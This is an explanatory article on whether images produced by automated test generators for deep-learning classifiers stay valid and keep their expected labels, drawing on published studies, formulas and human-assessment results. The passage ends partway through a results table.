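# Validity and label preservation of generated test images for deep-learning perception

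## What a generated test image claims, and four properties it may lack

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the names of a thousand everyday objects. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks. They learn their behaviour from labelled examples, and nobody can work out from the source code what they will do with a new picture, so engineers have to test them. Engineers usually hold back part of the labelled data, run the network on it and count the correct answers. This tests the network only on pictures that somebody has collected. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that collecting a larger, more representative and correctly labelled set is often impractical or very expensive. Software engineers have therefore written test generators, which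 are programs that make or alter images to find ones the model gets wrong.

A generator labels every image it makes, and usually no person looks at the image before the generator records a misclassification. That result is useful only if the label is still correct for the image. The four relevant properties are validity, label preservation, realism and being in-distribution. An image can have nearly any combination of them, but much of the literature uses "valid" for two or three at once.

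### From seed to reported failure

A generated test starts from a *seed*, which is either an image or a set of coordinates from which a generative model produces an image. The tester knows or assumes the correct label of that image. For example, the seed might be a handwritten 5 that the classifier labels correctly. The generator changes the image slightly, keeps 5 as the *expected label*, and runs the classifier again. If the classifier still outputs 5, the generator tries another change, and if it outputs 6, the generator reports a failure.

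Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a generator of this type whose steps are easy to follow. It discards any seed that the classifier already gets wrong, since the aim is to find a slight change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. From each remaining seed it makes 25 variants by adding random noise to the seed's coordinates, produces an image from each variant, and scores the image x as follows:

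fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), over all classes i other than the expected one

Here σ_i(x) is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the classifier gives to class i. If the classifier gives "5" a confidence of 0.90 and its nearest rival "6" a confidence of 0.06, the fitness is 0.84. If the two confidences are 0.45 and 0.50, the fitness is −0.05 and the classifier now predicts "6". The program keeps the ten variants with the lowest fitness, recombines and perturbs them to refill the population, and repeats this for at most 250 rounds. Whenever a round brings no improvement, it doubles the size of the noise. It stops at the first negative fitness and returns that image as a failure.

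Many other generators also reward images that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this approach. An error is still a deviation between the model's output and the expected result.

The expected label is set at the start and stays the same however much the image changes. The fitness formula does not depend on what the image shows. The search lowers the classifier's confidence in "5", and it can reach a negative score either by finding a 5 that the classifier misreads or by turning the 5 into something that is no longer a 5.

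Even the seed's own label may be unverified. When Maryam and colleagues used a model that encodes existing pictures, they took the seeds from a labelled test set. Their other models generated each seed image from random coordinates, and its label was the class that the experimenters had requested. The only check before the search began was that the classifier under test agreed with that label. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, show a generated image that people judged invalid even though the classifier agreed with its label. When they moved the image's coordinates closer to the generative model's average, people accepted the new image, but the classifier no longer agreed with the label.

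### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is a means of determining the correct output. *Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification* (Xu, Towey and colleagues, 2021) describes the oracle problem as arising when it is impossible or impractical to determine whether a program's output is correct, and names image classification as an area that faces it. A program that could reliably identify what any new image shows would itself be a perfect classifier, so there would be no need to test another one.

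People can act as the oracle, but they are slow. The procedure of Maryam and colleagues may produce up to 6,250 images for one seed (25 variants in each of 250 rounds), too many for any assessor to keep up with. Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people just to judge the final images from 15 generators.

The standard way around the problem is *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester checks a relation between the outputs for two inputs without needing to know the correct output for either. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know sin(0.7) can still run the program on 0.7 and π − 0.7 and report an error if the results differ. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) calls the original input the source test case and the input derived from it the follow-up test case. For generated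 test images, the seed is the source, the generated image is the follow-up, and the relation is that a small change to the image does not change its label.

Xu and colleagues state that a program that violates the relation must contain a fault. That holds for the sine function because the identity is a theorem, but the relation for images is an assumption about how people will read a picture after a program has altered it. The assumption is mostly true for faint noise and becomes less reliable as the change grows. A violation therefore shows that either the classifier or the assumption has failed, and the generator cannot determine which.

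DeepXplore, a generator from 2017, originally used another substitute for an oracle. It ran several networks trained on the same data and looked for images on which they disagreed. If two networks label the same picture differently, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester can know this without an expected label. But this reasoning also assumes that the picture has a right label. If the picture shows nothing in particular, two networks can disagree without either making a mistake worth fixing.

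Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, write the condition that a failure should meet as

oracle(X′) ≠ φ(X′)

where X′ is the generated image and φ(X′) is the model's prediction. That is the right condition. In an automated run, however, the left-hand side has to come from somewhere, and what the program actually compares with the prediction is the expected label. Whether the two conditions pick out the same images is an empirical question that only people looking at the images can settle.

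### Three kinds of generator and four image sets

Some generators directly change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image, pastes in a small patch of random pixels, or raises the pixel values in random squares, while DLFuzz adds noise. Riccio and Tonella think most of the resulting images are more like a malicious attacker's work than anything a deployed camera would capture, and are therefore more useful for security testing than for functional testing.

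A second group uses a generative model, which produces images from a compact set of coordinates called a *latent space*. The test generator changes these coordinates instead of editing pixels directly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns its coordinates by compressing training images and rebuilding them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step until an image remains. Sinvad, for example, adds a random value to one latent coordinate at a time, and small changes like these can alter the style, pose or colour of the whole object.

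The remaining approach edits a structured description of the image. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into vector graphics (a list of control points that define curves), shifts some of the points, and redraws the digit. This requires a good description of the domain. Riccio and Tonella found none for photographs of everyday objects, so they ran DeepJanus only on digits.

Four public image sets recur throughout this research:

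- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. Every digit sits in the centre on a black background, which makes the set easy to learn and, as will appear, easy to fall outside of.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds about 600,000 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house-number plates, at 32 by 32 pixels. Colours and backgrounds vary, and a neighbouring digit often intrudes at the edge, so even people struggle with some of them.
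- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Backgrounds, lighting and the orientation of the object all vary.
- ImageNet, in the version that researchers use for classification, has 1,000 classes of real-world things such as "pizza" or "teddy bear". Riccio and Tonella count 1,431,167 images in it, and most classifiers take them in at around 224 by 224 pixels.

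### A network cannot refuse an input

The oracle problem would do less harm if classifiers rejected meaningless images, as ordinary programs often reject bad inputs. A square-root function, for example, can raise an exception when it receives −4. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes the specification of a conventional component as a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ ∪ {e}, where e is the error response. The code first checks whether the input is valid, then either runs its main logic or returns e. A typical neural network is a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, so it cannot return e.

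A classifier accepts any grid of numbers of the right size. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals. If it is given a picture of a car, it returns the name of an animal without raising an exception. If a test generator starts producing images that depict nothing, the network still returns animal names, and the generator records a failure whenever the name differs from the expected one.

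In conventional code, a malformed input runs through the validation and error-handling code but not the main logic, so the execution trace reveals it. Dola and colleagues compared this with LeNet-1, a small digit classifier with 52 neurons. They took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid images that DLFuzz had produced, where "invalid" meant unlike the training data. The valid images together activated 24 neurons, and the invalid images together activated 23 of those 24. A simple list of which neurons fired would not have separated the two groups.

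### Four properties

Since the program does not define which inputs make sense, somebody else has to. Riccio and Tonella proposed a definition that rests on people: a valid input is one that human domain experts recognise as part of the input domain, or, in their gloss, "an input to which a human can confidently assign a label" from that domain. With this as the starting point, four terms can have fixed meanings:

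- An image is *valid* if a competent person recognises it as belonging to the task's domain and can confidently give it one of the task's labels.
- It is *label-preserving* if it is valid and people give it the same label as the generator expects.
- It is *realistic* if it looks like something a real camera could have recorded.
- It is *in-distribution* if it is statistically similar to the data on which the model under test trained.

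Validity in this sense is relative to a task. A sharp photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier but valid for one trained on CIFAR-10, which includes vehicle classes. It also depends on who is competent to judge the image. Any literate adult can read a house number, but not tell whether an insulator on a power line is cracked. The definition doesn't specify which label the person must pick, so label preservation needs a separate term. If a generator turns a 5 into a flawless 6 but keeps the label 5, the image is valid but its label is wrong.

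For a generated image x, let y be the expected label, f(x) the classifier's output, and h(x) the label that competent people give the image, with h(x) = ∅ when they cannot confidently give one. The image is valid when h(x) ≠ ∅ and label-preserving when h(x) = y. The generator reports a failure whenever f(x) ≠ y, but it is a *true failure* only if h(x) = y as well.

A reported failure may not be a true failure for several reasons. People may not recognise anything in the image, so that h(x) = ∅ and there is no right answer for the classifier to miss. People may agree with the classifier, so that f(x) = h(x) and its answer is correct. Or the seed may have been a 5, while people read the generated image as a 6 and the classifier answers 8. The original report, "5 mistaken for 8", is then false. The classifier is still wrong, but a tester learns this only by having the image relabelled.

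Such a generator also misses one kind of error entirely. Suppose the change has turned the 5 into what everybody reads as a 6, and the classifier still answers 5. The expected label y is also still 5, so f(x) = y and the test passes even though the classifier is wrong. Research on test generators pays little attention to this case, probably because the search looks only for changed answers, but it follows from the same assumption as the false alarms.

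Realism is separate from validity and label preservation. Riccio and Tonella point out in a footnote that a digitally modified image of a dog may look extremely unrealistic but still be recognisable as an animal. Conversely, a photograph of a car is entirely realistic but invalid for an animal classifier. A realism score should therefore not be used as a validity score. Weissl and colleagues report that human evaluators rated their images up to 90% more realistic than those of existing methods, but this result alone does not show whether people would give those images the expected labels.

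Closeness to the training data differs from the other three properties because no person needs to look at the image to decide it. It depends on the training set and the similarity measure, so an image that counts as close may no longer do so if either changes.

### What other authors mean by "valid"

The most important competing definition of validity is being in-distribution. Dola and colleagues define valid inputs as those from the distribution that the training examples represent, and call everything else invalid. In practice, they estimate how probable an image is under a generative model of the training data (a VAE in most of their experiments) and reject improbable ones. To set the cut-off, they need examples of invalid inputs, which they take from a different image set. For a classifier of MNIST digits they use pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and for SVHN they use CIFAR-10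 photographs.

There is a reasonable argument for defining a valid input as one from the training distribution. Training gives grounds to expect a network to be accurate only on inputs of the kind it trained on. Dola and colleagues write this as a probability of at least 1 − ε that the network matches the specification, given that the input is valid. On that view, a digit classifier is no more at fault for misreading a strange picture than a square-root function is for failing on −4. But Riccio and Tonella describe the purpose of generated tests as finding out whether a system copes with inputs beyond its original data, because that data seldom represents everything the system will meet in the field. Someone who easily reads a slightly smudged 7 will expect a digit reader to do the same, whether or not the training set contained smudges. If the smudged 7 falls outside the training distribution,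 the in-distribution definition excludes the test and the weakness stays hidden, whereas the human definition counts the test as valid.

The two meanings are easily confused. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) first describes valid inputs as those that fall within the expected distribution and satisfy the constraints of the training data. It then introduces Riccio and Tonella's human criterion with the words "in particular", as if it were a special case. The paper's own method uses another meaning, in which an original picture and its transformed version form a valid pair if the second is a legitimate modification of the first. The pictures came from SmartInside AI, a company that detects faults in power grids and wanted to test its system on Canadian weather using photographs it had taken in South Korea. The paper shows three versions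 of one photograph with artificial snow. One is valid. Another is invalid because the white-out would prevent even an expert from finding a fault by eye, which matches the human definition well. The third is invalid because its snowflakes are nonsensical, which sounds more like a complaint about realism.

Merabishvili and colleagues merge validity with label preservation. They describe valid inputs as plausible and human-recognisable, but their annotators judge whether an image is plausible *for its class*. If the generator produced a flawless 6 when the intended class was 5, the image would fit the description but fail the annotators' test. Their term "screening validity" adds another sense of validity, which requires that the classifier under test predict the expected class with enough confidence and that the image closely match a reference image.

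Researchers who adopt the human definition do not always apply it strictly either. Maryam and colleagues define valid images as those that people recognise as part of the input domain, but then explain that invalid images may not merit analysis because they "cannot be observed in the real world", which is a statement about realism. Biagiola, Tonella and Riccio (2026) keep closer to the definition. They treat an input as invalid if it falls outside the semantic domain of the task. They also describe a critical mismatch between the criteria of people and those of automated validators (programs that judge whether generated images are valid), and call these validators merely a proxy for validity as human testers perceive it.

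Each of these usages is acceptable if the reader knows which one is meant. "40% of the generated images were invalid" can mean that people failed to recognise 40% of them, that a model of the training data assigned a low probability to 40%, or that 40% no longer showed the class on the label. The same images can be valid in one sense and invalid in another.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to images of the sort that generators produce.

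| Image, with its expected label | Valid | Label-preserving | Realistic | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 5 that now reads as a 6 (expected: 5) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clear MNIST-style digit with grey noise behind it (expected: the same digit) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A dog crudely pasted into a photograph (expected: dog) | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the measure |
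| An incoherent patchwork with photographic texture (expected: pizza) | No | No | No | Yes, if the measure looks at texture |
| A digit that people read either way (expected: one of the readings) | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| A pedestrian hidden by generated fog (expected: pedestrian) | Yes, unless the fog hides everything | No | Yes | Only if the training data include such fog |

The altered 5 most weakens a generator's claims because three of the four properties hold. The image would pass a validity check, a realism check and a comparison with the training data, which contains many 6s. Only a person, or a check that names the digit as a person would, can catch the error. Such errors also occur in practice. Riccio and Tonella started every digit test from a 5, and they show a house number, made by Sinvad from one of these seeds, that the assessors read as a 1.

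The digit on grey noise has the opposite mismatch, since people can read it but it is unlike the training data. All MNIST images have a black background, and automated checks based on resemblance rejected many readable digits on faintly grey ones. Realism is marked "doubtful" because Riccio and Tonella remark that pixel corruptions of this kind are hard to observe in the real world unless a camera malfunctions. "Yes" would also be reasonable, since a faulty camera is still a real camera. The verdict on the last property would probably change too if the digit came from SVHN, where backgrounds have no fixed colour.

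The dog picture and the patchwork are both unrealistic, and both consist of pieces of real photographs or something very like them. A person can name what the dog picture shows, but not what the patchwork shows. Riccio and Tonella found such patchworks when they ran Sinvad on ImageNet. The automated validators accepted all of the Sinvad images because the low-level features were familiar from the training set, but human assessors saw an incoherent jumble in some of them. A measure that responds to texture would probably also accept the dog picture, which is valid, but not because a person can recognize the dog.

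The digit that people read either way is harder to classify. Strictly, it is invalid, but only because validity requires people to recognise the digit "confidently", and someone who hesitates between 4 and 9 recognises a digit without being confident in one label. A tester might still want to treat this image differently from the patchwork, which looks nothing like it. Surveys tend not to identify such images. For digits, Riccio and Tonella let assessors choose one of the ten classes or "not a handwritten digit", but not "could be either". They counted an image as valid if both of its assessors assigned it some class in the domain. Read literally, this rule makes a digit valid even if one assessor called it 4 and the other called it 9. That digit is then left out of the label preservation figures, which cover only images without disagreement.

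Ambiguous digits are also likely to be common among generated images, because some generators aim for the border between classes. Merabishvili and colleagues describe *boundary testing* as a search for regions where the classifier's confidence is nearly equal for two classes. If the classifier is good, many of the images in these regions will also be ambiguous to people.

The fog differs from the other cases because the pedestrian is still in the street, so the expected label remains true of the scene but no longer describes what is visible in the image. A competent person looking at the edited image would say that the road is empty or, if the fog covers everything, that they cannot tell. Under the definitions above, the image fails to preserve its label in both cases, and a detector that reports no pedestrian gives the same answer as a person who says the road is empty. The power-grid engineers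 likewise ruled out the white-out photograph because a system should not fail a test that an expert with the same picture could not pass.

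## How generators try to keep the label, and how they lose it

Designers of test generators need some reason to expect that the seed's label will still fit the new image. Some generators keep the new image close to the seed, pixel by pixel. Others limit corruption to levels at which people can still recognize what the image shows, search among images that a generative model produces, or edit a description of the object instead of its pixels. All of these methods rely on an assumption about what people will see in the new image, and the label no longer fits where that assumption is wrong.

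### Limits on pixel change

Let x be the seed and x* the new image. A distance limit demands that

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the tester permits. The ℓ₀ measure of size is the number of changed pixels, the ℓ₂ measure is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel move by up to a tenth of that range.

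Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, spell out what such a limit assumes, which is that people give every image within it the same label as the seed. For any one image there is a smallest change that breaks this assumption by producing a different class. In the notation used earlier, its size is

ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖, over all changes Δ for which h(x + Δ) is a label other than h(x)

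Because ε*(x) does not account for changes that only make the image unreadable, even a limit below it does not guarantee validity. The value of ε*(x) also varies from image to image, and nobody knows it in advance.

No value of ε can allow all harmless changes and exclude all harmful ones, because the two kinds can have the same size. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a change with an ℓ₂ size of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, whereas random noise of the same size is invisible.

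A distance is aligned with human judgement if every image of the seed's class is closer to the seed than any image of another class. With such a distance, a tester could store one example of each class and label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, so the tester still faces the oracle problem.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether they could turn MNIST digits into other digits without exceeding the usual limits on pixel changes. For each of 100 test images, their program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, and could rotate, shift, shear or resize each candidate to improve the fit. Under the ℓ₀ limit, it then copied into the test image only the patches of pixels that seemed to matter for the change of digit. Under the ℓ∞ limit, it blended the test image towards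 a digit of another class until the pixels reached the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An altered digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on one label other than the original.

| Kind of change | Share of images in which people saw a different digit |
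|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ₀, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ₀ attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Carelessness among the evaluators can't explain the results, since they agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when its digit has changed but the classifier keeps its old answer. A generator misses this error entirely. The most striking case involves a network whose builders had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 would alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators only 63% of the time.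 On the hand-made images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct that the network's answer stays the same, but it assumes that the digit does too.

Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse. On the ℓ₀ images in which people saw a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a network designed to withstand ℓ₀ changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported this pattern, also with 40 evaluators. The pattern matters to testers who retrain a model on generated images, because every image that no longer matches its label trains the model to ignore a difference that people can see.

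Tramèr and colleagues were trying to change the digit, so the percentages in the table do not estimate how often an ordinary generator loses the label. Random noise within the same limits would rarely change the digit. But a generator's changes are not random, because its search favours those that lower the classifier's confidence in the old digit.

MNIST digits are also easy to alter, since each consists of a few strokes on black. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no other image set had models that withstood sizeable changes. Limits on changes to photographs are usually much tighter, but they can also fail to preserve the label. In an earlier result that Tramèr and colleagues cite, an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

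Riccio and Tonella note that a generator limited to small pixel changes may never move far from its seed images, so large regions of valid input go untested.

### Limits set by human performance

The power-grid engineers' rule, that a system should not be marked as failing a test that an expert could not pass, suggests another kind of limit. Testers can corrupt an image until people begin to make mistakes. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured that point for eight kinds of corruption.

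They first needed a common scale. The setting of a brightness filter won't do, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can wash it out. Instead they used two existing measures of image quality. Visual information fidelity (VIF) is 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original, lower when it is worse and above 1 when it is better. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when the change is invisible. The amount of visual change is then

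Δv = 0 if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1, and Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". For each corruption, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of an original picture and a corrupted version. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find the threshold t_c, where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. A second threshold, t_p, marks where people stop giving the corrupted picture the answer they gave to the original, so it is closer to label preservation.

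| Corruption | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
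| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People tolerated nearly any amount of blur on ImageNet images but much less colour jitter, so a single distance limit for all corruptions would be too strict for some and too loose for others. The thresholds also differ between the two image sets, and Hu and colleagues say that testers cannot reuse thresholds from one set on the other. Most are lower on CIFAR-10, as one might expect with such small images, but the t_p for contrast is three times as high there, which is hard to explain by resolution.

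The thresholds are averages, so a group of pictures can pass the statistical test even if a few of them no longer show a car. This matters when the classifier also makes few errors. When Hu and colleagues checked ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, against the limit for Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 0.45 percentage points lower than on the originals. They could not rule out a real drop, so ResNet50 failed the requirement. But a test on 1,000 pictures, split into intervals, would probably miss a half-point drop in human accuracy.

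The forced choice also hides invalid images. A viewer who can't recognise anything in an image still has to answer "car" or "not car", and "not car" is correct for half of the originals. A corruption that destroys a picture of a dog may therefore appear to have preserved its label. The short viewing time probably has the opposite effect and makes some valid images appear invalid, since people could recognise some of them if they had more than a fifth of a second to look.

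This method suits changes that degrade the whole picture, such as noise, blur or frost. VIF models a change as a local loss of signal plus added noise, which doesn't describe turning a 5 into a clean 6, so generators that redraw the object need other safeguards.

### Search in a latent space

The genetic search of Maryam and colleagues, whose main loop the previous section described, changes an image by adding random noise to its latent coordinates z:

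z′ = z + δ · n

Each entry of n comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and δ is the step size. The number of coordinates ranges from 100 for some of the GANs to 16,384 for the diffusion models. Maryam and colleagues started δ at either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the coordinates' range. Because δ doubles after each round without improvement, ten such rounds in a row multiply it by 1,024 and turn the smaller starting step into about a tenth of the range. Any improvement resets δ to its starting value. The search therefore takes its longest steps from the seeds that the classifier recognises most reliably.

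The fitness function, σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), rewards changes to the image's true class. If a classifier agreed with people about every image, its confidence in "5" would fall below its confidence in "6" only once the picture had become a 6. The search could then reach a negative score only by changing the digit, and every failure it reported would be false. Real classifiers make mistakes, so some negative scores are true failures, but there are fewer of these to find in a better classifier.

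The search starts moving towards another class well before the digit has changed. A shape halfway between a 5 and a 6 will usually score lower than a clean 5, so the program keeps it as a parent for the next round. The MNIST classifier in this study had an accuracy of 99.46%, yet with the larger starting step the search reported a failure for all 99 usable seeds of the VAE. Only 36 of those 99 images were accepted as digits by both assessors and still showed the expected digit.

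Even so, Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger starting step harmed validity or label preservation. They credit this to mechanisms that tie the image to the training data or to the requested class.

### Clamping, conditioning and guidance

Clamping limits the coordinates to the range of values seen in training, moving any value outside that range to the nearest bound. In preliminary experiments, Maryam and colleagues found it essential for keeping images valid. It does much less to preserve the label, because the bounds enclose the coordinates of every class. The coordinates of a 5 can move to those of a 6 without reaching either bound.

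Clamping also allows points far from those produced in training. The VAE for MNIST has 400 coordinates. If each follows a standard normal distribution, a typical point lies about √400 = 20 units from the centre. If the bounds were −4 and 4, a point with every coordinate at a bound would satisfy them but lie 80 units from the centre, unlike anything training produced. Repeated large steps followed by clamping push points in that direction.

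The GANs in the study are conditional, meaning they generate an image from both coordinates and a requested class label. The search changes only the coordinates, so the requested label stays "5" throughout. This preserves the label only to the extent that the GAN has learned to produce the requested class at every point the search can reach. The VAEs had no label input and relied on their labelled seeds. With the larger step, the conditional GANs kept the label more often than the VAEs on MNIST but less often on CIFAR-10, so conditioning alone did not ensure better label preservation.

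The diffusion models take a text prompt that names the domain and the class. A number called the guidance scale sets how closely the image follows the prompt, and higher values give closer adherence but less variety. Maryam and colleagues used 3.5 to create the seeds and 1.4 during the search, which they say promotes diversity among the seeds and label adherence during mutation. By their own description of the parameter, these values do the reverse. The prompt therefore constrains the image least during the search, which is pulling the image away from its class. A tester could raise the scale during the search, but the images would be less varied.

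### Truncation

Truncation pulls an image's coordinates towards the average. Merabishvili and colleagues studied it in StyleGAN2, a type of GAN that converts its random input into a second set of coordinates, w, before drawing the image. With w̄ as the average of these coordinates, truncation replaces w by

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with 0 < ψ ≤ 1

A ψ of 1 changes nothing, and a ψ of 0.6 removes 40% of the distance to the average. Images near the average tend to look more typical of the training data and more like one another.

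To test the effect of truncation, Merabishvili and colleagues blended the coordinates of each seed with those of a rival class and searched for the smallest share of the rival that changed the classifier's answer. They collected 25 such images for each value of ψ and asked two assessors whether each was still a valid example of the seed's class. On MNIST, the assessors accepted 11 of the 25 images without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 13, 17 and 16. On the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST, they accepted 23 without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

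With 25 images per setting, the gain of four on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The gain of nine on MNIST is less likely to be chance, although 0.6 was the best of several values tried and the acceptance rate did not rise steadily as ψ fell. Truncation also reduced the average perceptual distance between accepted MNIST images, a measure of their variety, from 0.194 to 0.152. The tester gets more usable images, but they are more alike and closer to the model's training data.

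An adaptive version starts each seed at ψ = 1 and lowers ψ only until the seed passes an automatic screening. On MNIST it needed 161 seeds to fill its quota, against 504 without truncation, which saved a good deal of computing. The assessors accepted 15 of its 25 images, so it preserved fewer labels than a fixed ψ of 0.6.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without a rival class, lowering ψ until the classifier's prediction changed. The assessors accepted 19 of 25 images on MNIST and all 25 on Fashion MNIST. This procedure does not steer the image towards another class, which may be why so many images kept their labels.

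### Sorting features by their effect on the label

A generator can also allow some label changes if it can identify which edits cause them. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) built the generator Detect on this idea in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. Detect uses a still later set of StyleGAN coordinates, the 9,088 channels that control how the image is drawn. Many of these channels each affect one visible attribute, such as a person's eyebrows or glasses, so Detect can change a single attribute and leave most of the picture alone.

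Chen and colleagues call a feature *task-relevant* if changing it alone can change the correct label, and *task-irrelevant* if it never does. For a classifier that detects glasses, the presence of glasses is relevant and skin colour is not. Detect finds the channels that strongly affect the classifier and alters each of them in several images. For each image, it gives a vision-language model the original, the altered version and a map of the difference, then uses the model's majority answer across the images to classify the channel as relevant or irrelevant. If the channel is irrelevant, Detect keeps the original label and treats a large shift in the classifier's output as a fault. If it is relevant, Detect searches for images at which the classifier's answer changes and has the vision-language model relabel them.

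This approach does not assume that all small changes are harmless, but it makes two other assumptions. The first is that a channel behaves the same way in every image, so that one judged irrelevant never changes the label. A majority vote over a few samples cannot establish that. The second is that each channel controls a separate attribute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is imperfect. If an edit clearly changes something relevant and also causes small side effects, they classify the channel as relevant.

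The other assumption is that the vision-language model judges correctly. They left out the sorting step for dog breeds because they expected a general-purpose model to be unreliable on them. They also left it out for cars, reasoning that their generator draws only cars, so every feature must be irrelevant. That would hold only if every drawing were still recognisable as a car.

### Edits to a structured description

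DeepJanus edits only the curves of a digit, not latent coordinates, so it cannot add grey speckle or change the background. Riccio and Tonella argue that such edits stay realistic if the description of the curves has suitable constraints. On MNIST, 93% of the valid images kept their label. But the description does not specify which curves make a 5, so moving a few control points can still close the lower loop and produce a 6.

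Riccio and Tonella then applied the same description to SVHN, because both datasets contain digits. Only 9% of the valid images generated from SVHN kept their label. The redrawn house numbers kept the outlines of the digits but were black and white. A handwritten MNIST digit is little more than its outline, so the curves capture nearly everything that people use to read it. A cropped house number may have low contrast, shading or part of a neighbouring digit at the edge, and a two-tone tracing probably turns some of that into strokes. If so, the description was already a poor copy of the seed before DeepJanus moved any points.

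## What people see in generated test images

The percentages for DeepJanus come from people who chose labels for its images. Two research teams have run surveys of this kind for most of the generators described so far. The larger survey covers only generators built on generative models, but readers can use its counts to see how many of the reported failures in each batch were true failures.

### Fifteen generators and 364 assessors

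Maryam and colleagues tested a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, "teddy bear" and "pizza". For each of the 15 resulting generators, they ran the genetic search from 100 seeds, once with each of the two starting steps. They did not judge the results with automated validators, because validators that compare images with the training data ignore label preservation.

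They sent the reported failures to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They divided the images, without overlap, among 182 surveys of about ten images each, and two people answered each survey.

The assessors had to name what each image showed and were not asked whether the generator's label was right. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they could choose one of the ten classes or a button such as "Not a handwritten digit". ImageNet has too many classes (1,000) to list, so its options were the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier most often predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

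These menus affect the results. Someone who sees a chair in a CIFAR-10 image has no suitable option, since a chair is a real-world object but not one of the ten classes. On ImageNet, the same person can choose "Another real-world object", which probably counts as a valid answer. An ImageNet image can therefore pass as valid more easily than a CIFAR-10 image of the same quality.

To keep out careless assessors, Maryam and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. They also put one image with an obvious answer in each survey and discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. A person clicking at random among eleven buttons would pass this check about one time in eleven. The check also does not catch people who pay attention but guess when an image is hard to read.

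The table shows the results at the larger starting step. Each cell gives the number of reported failures, how many of those both assessors judged valid, and how many of the valid images kept the expected label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
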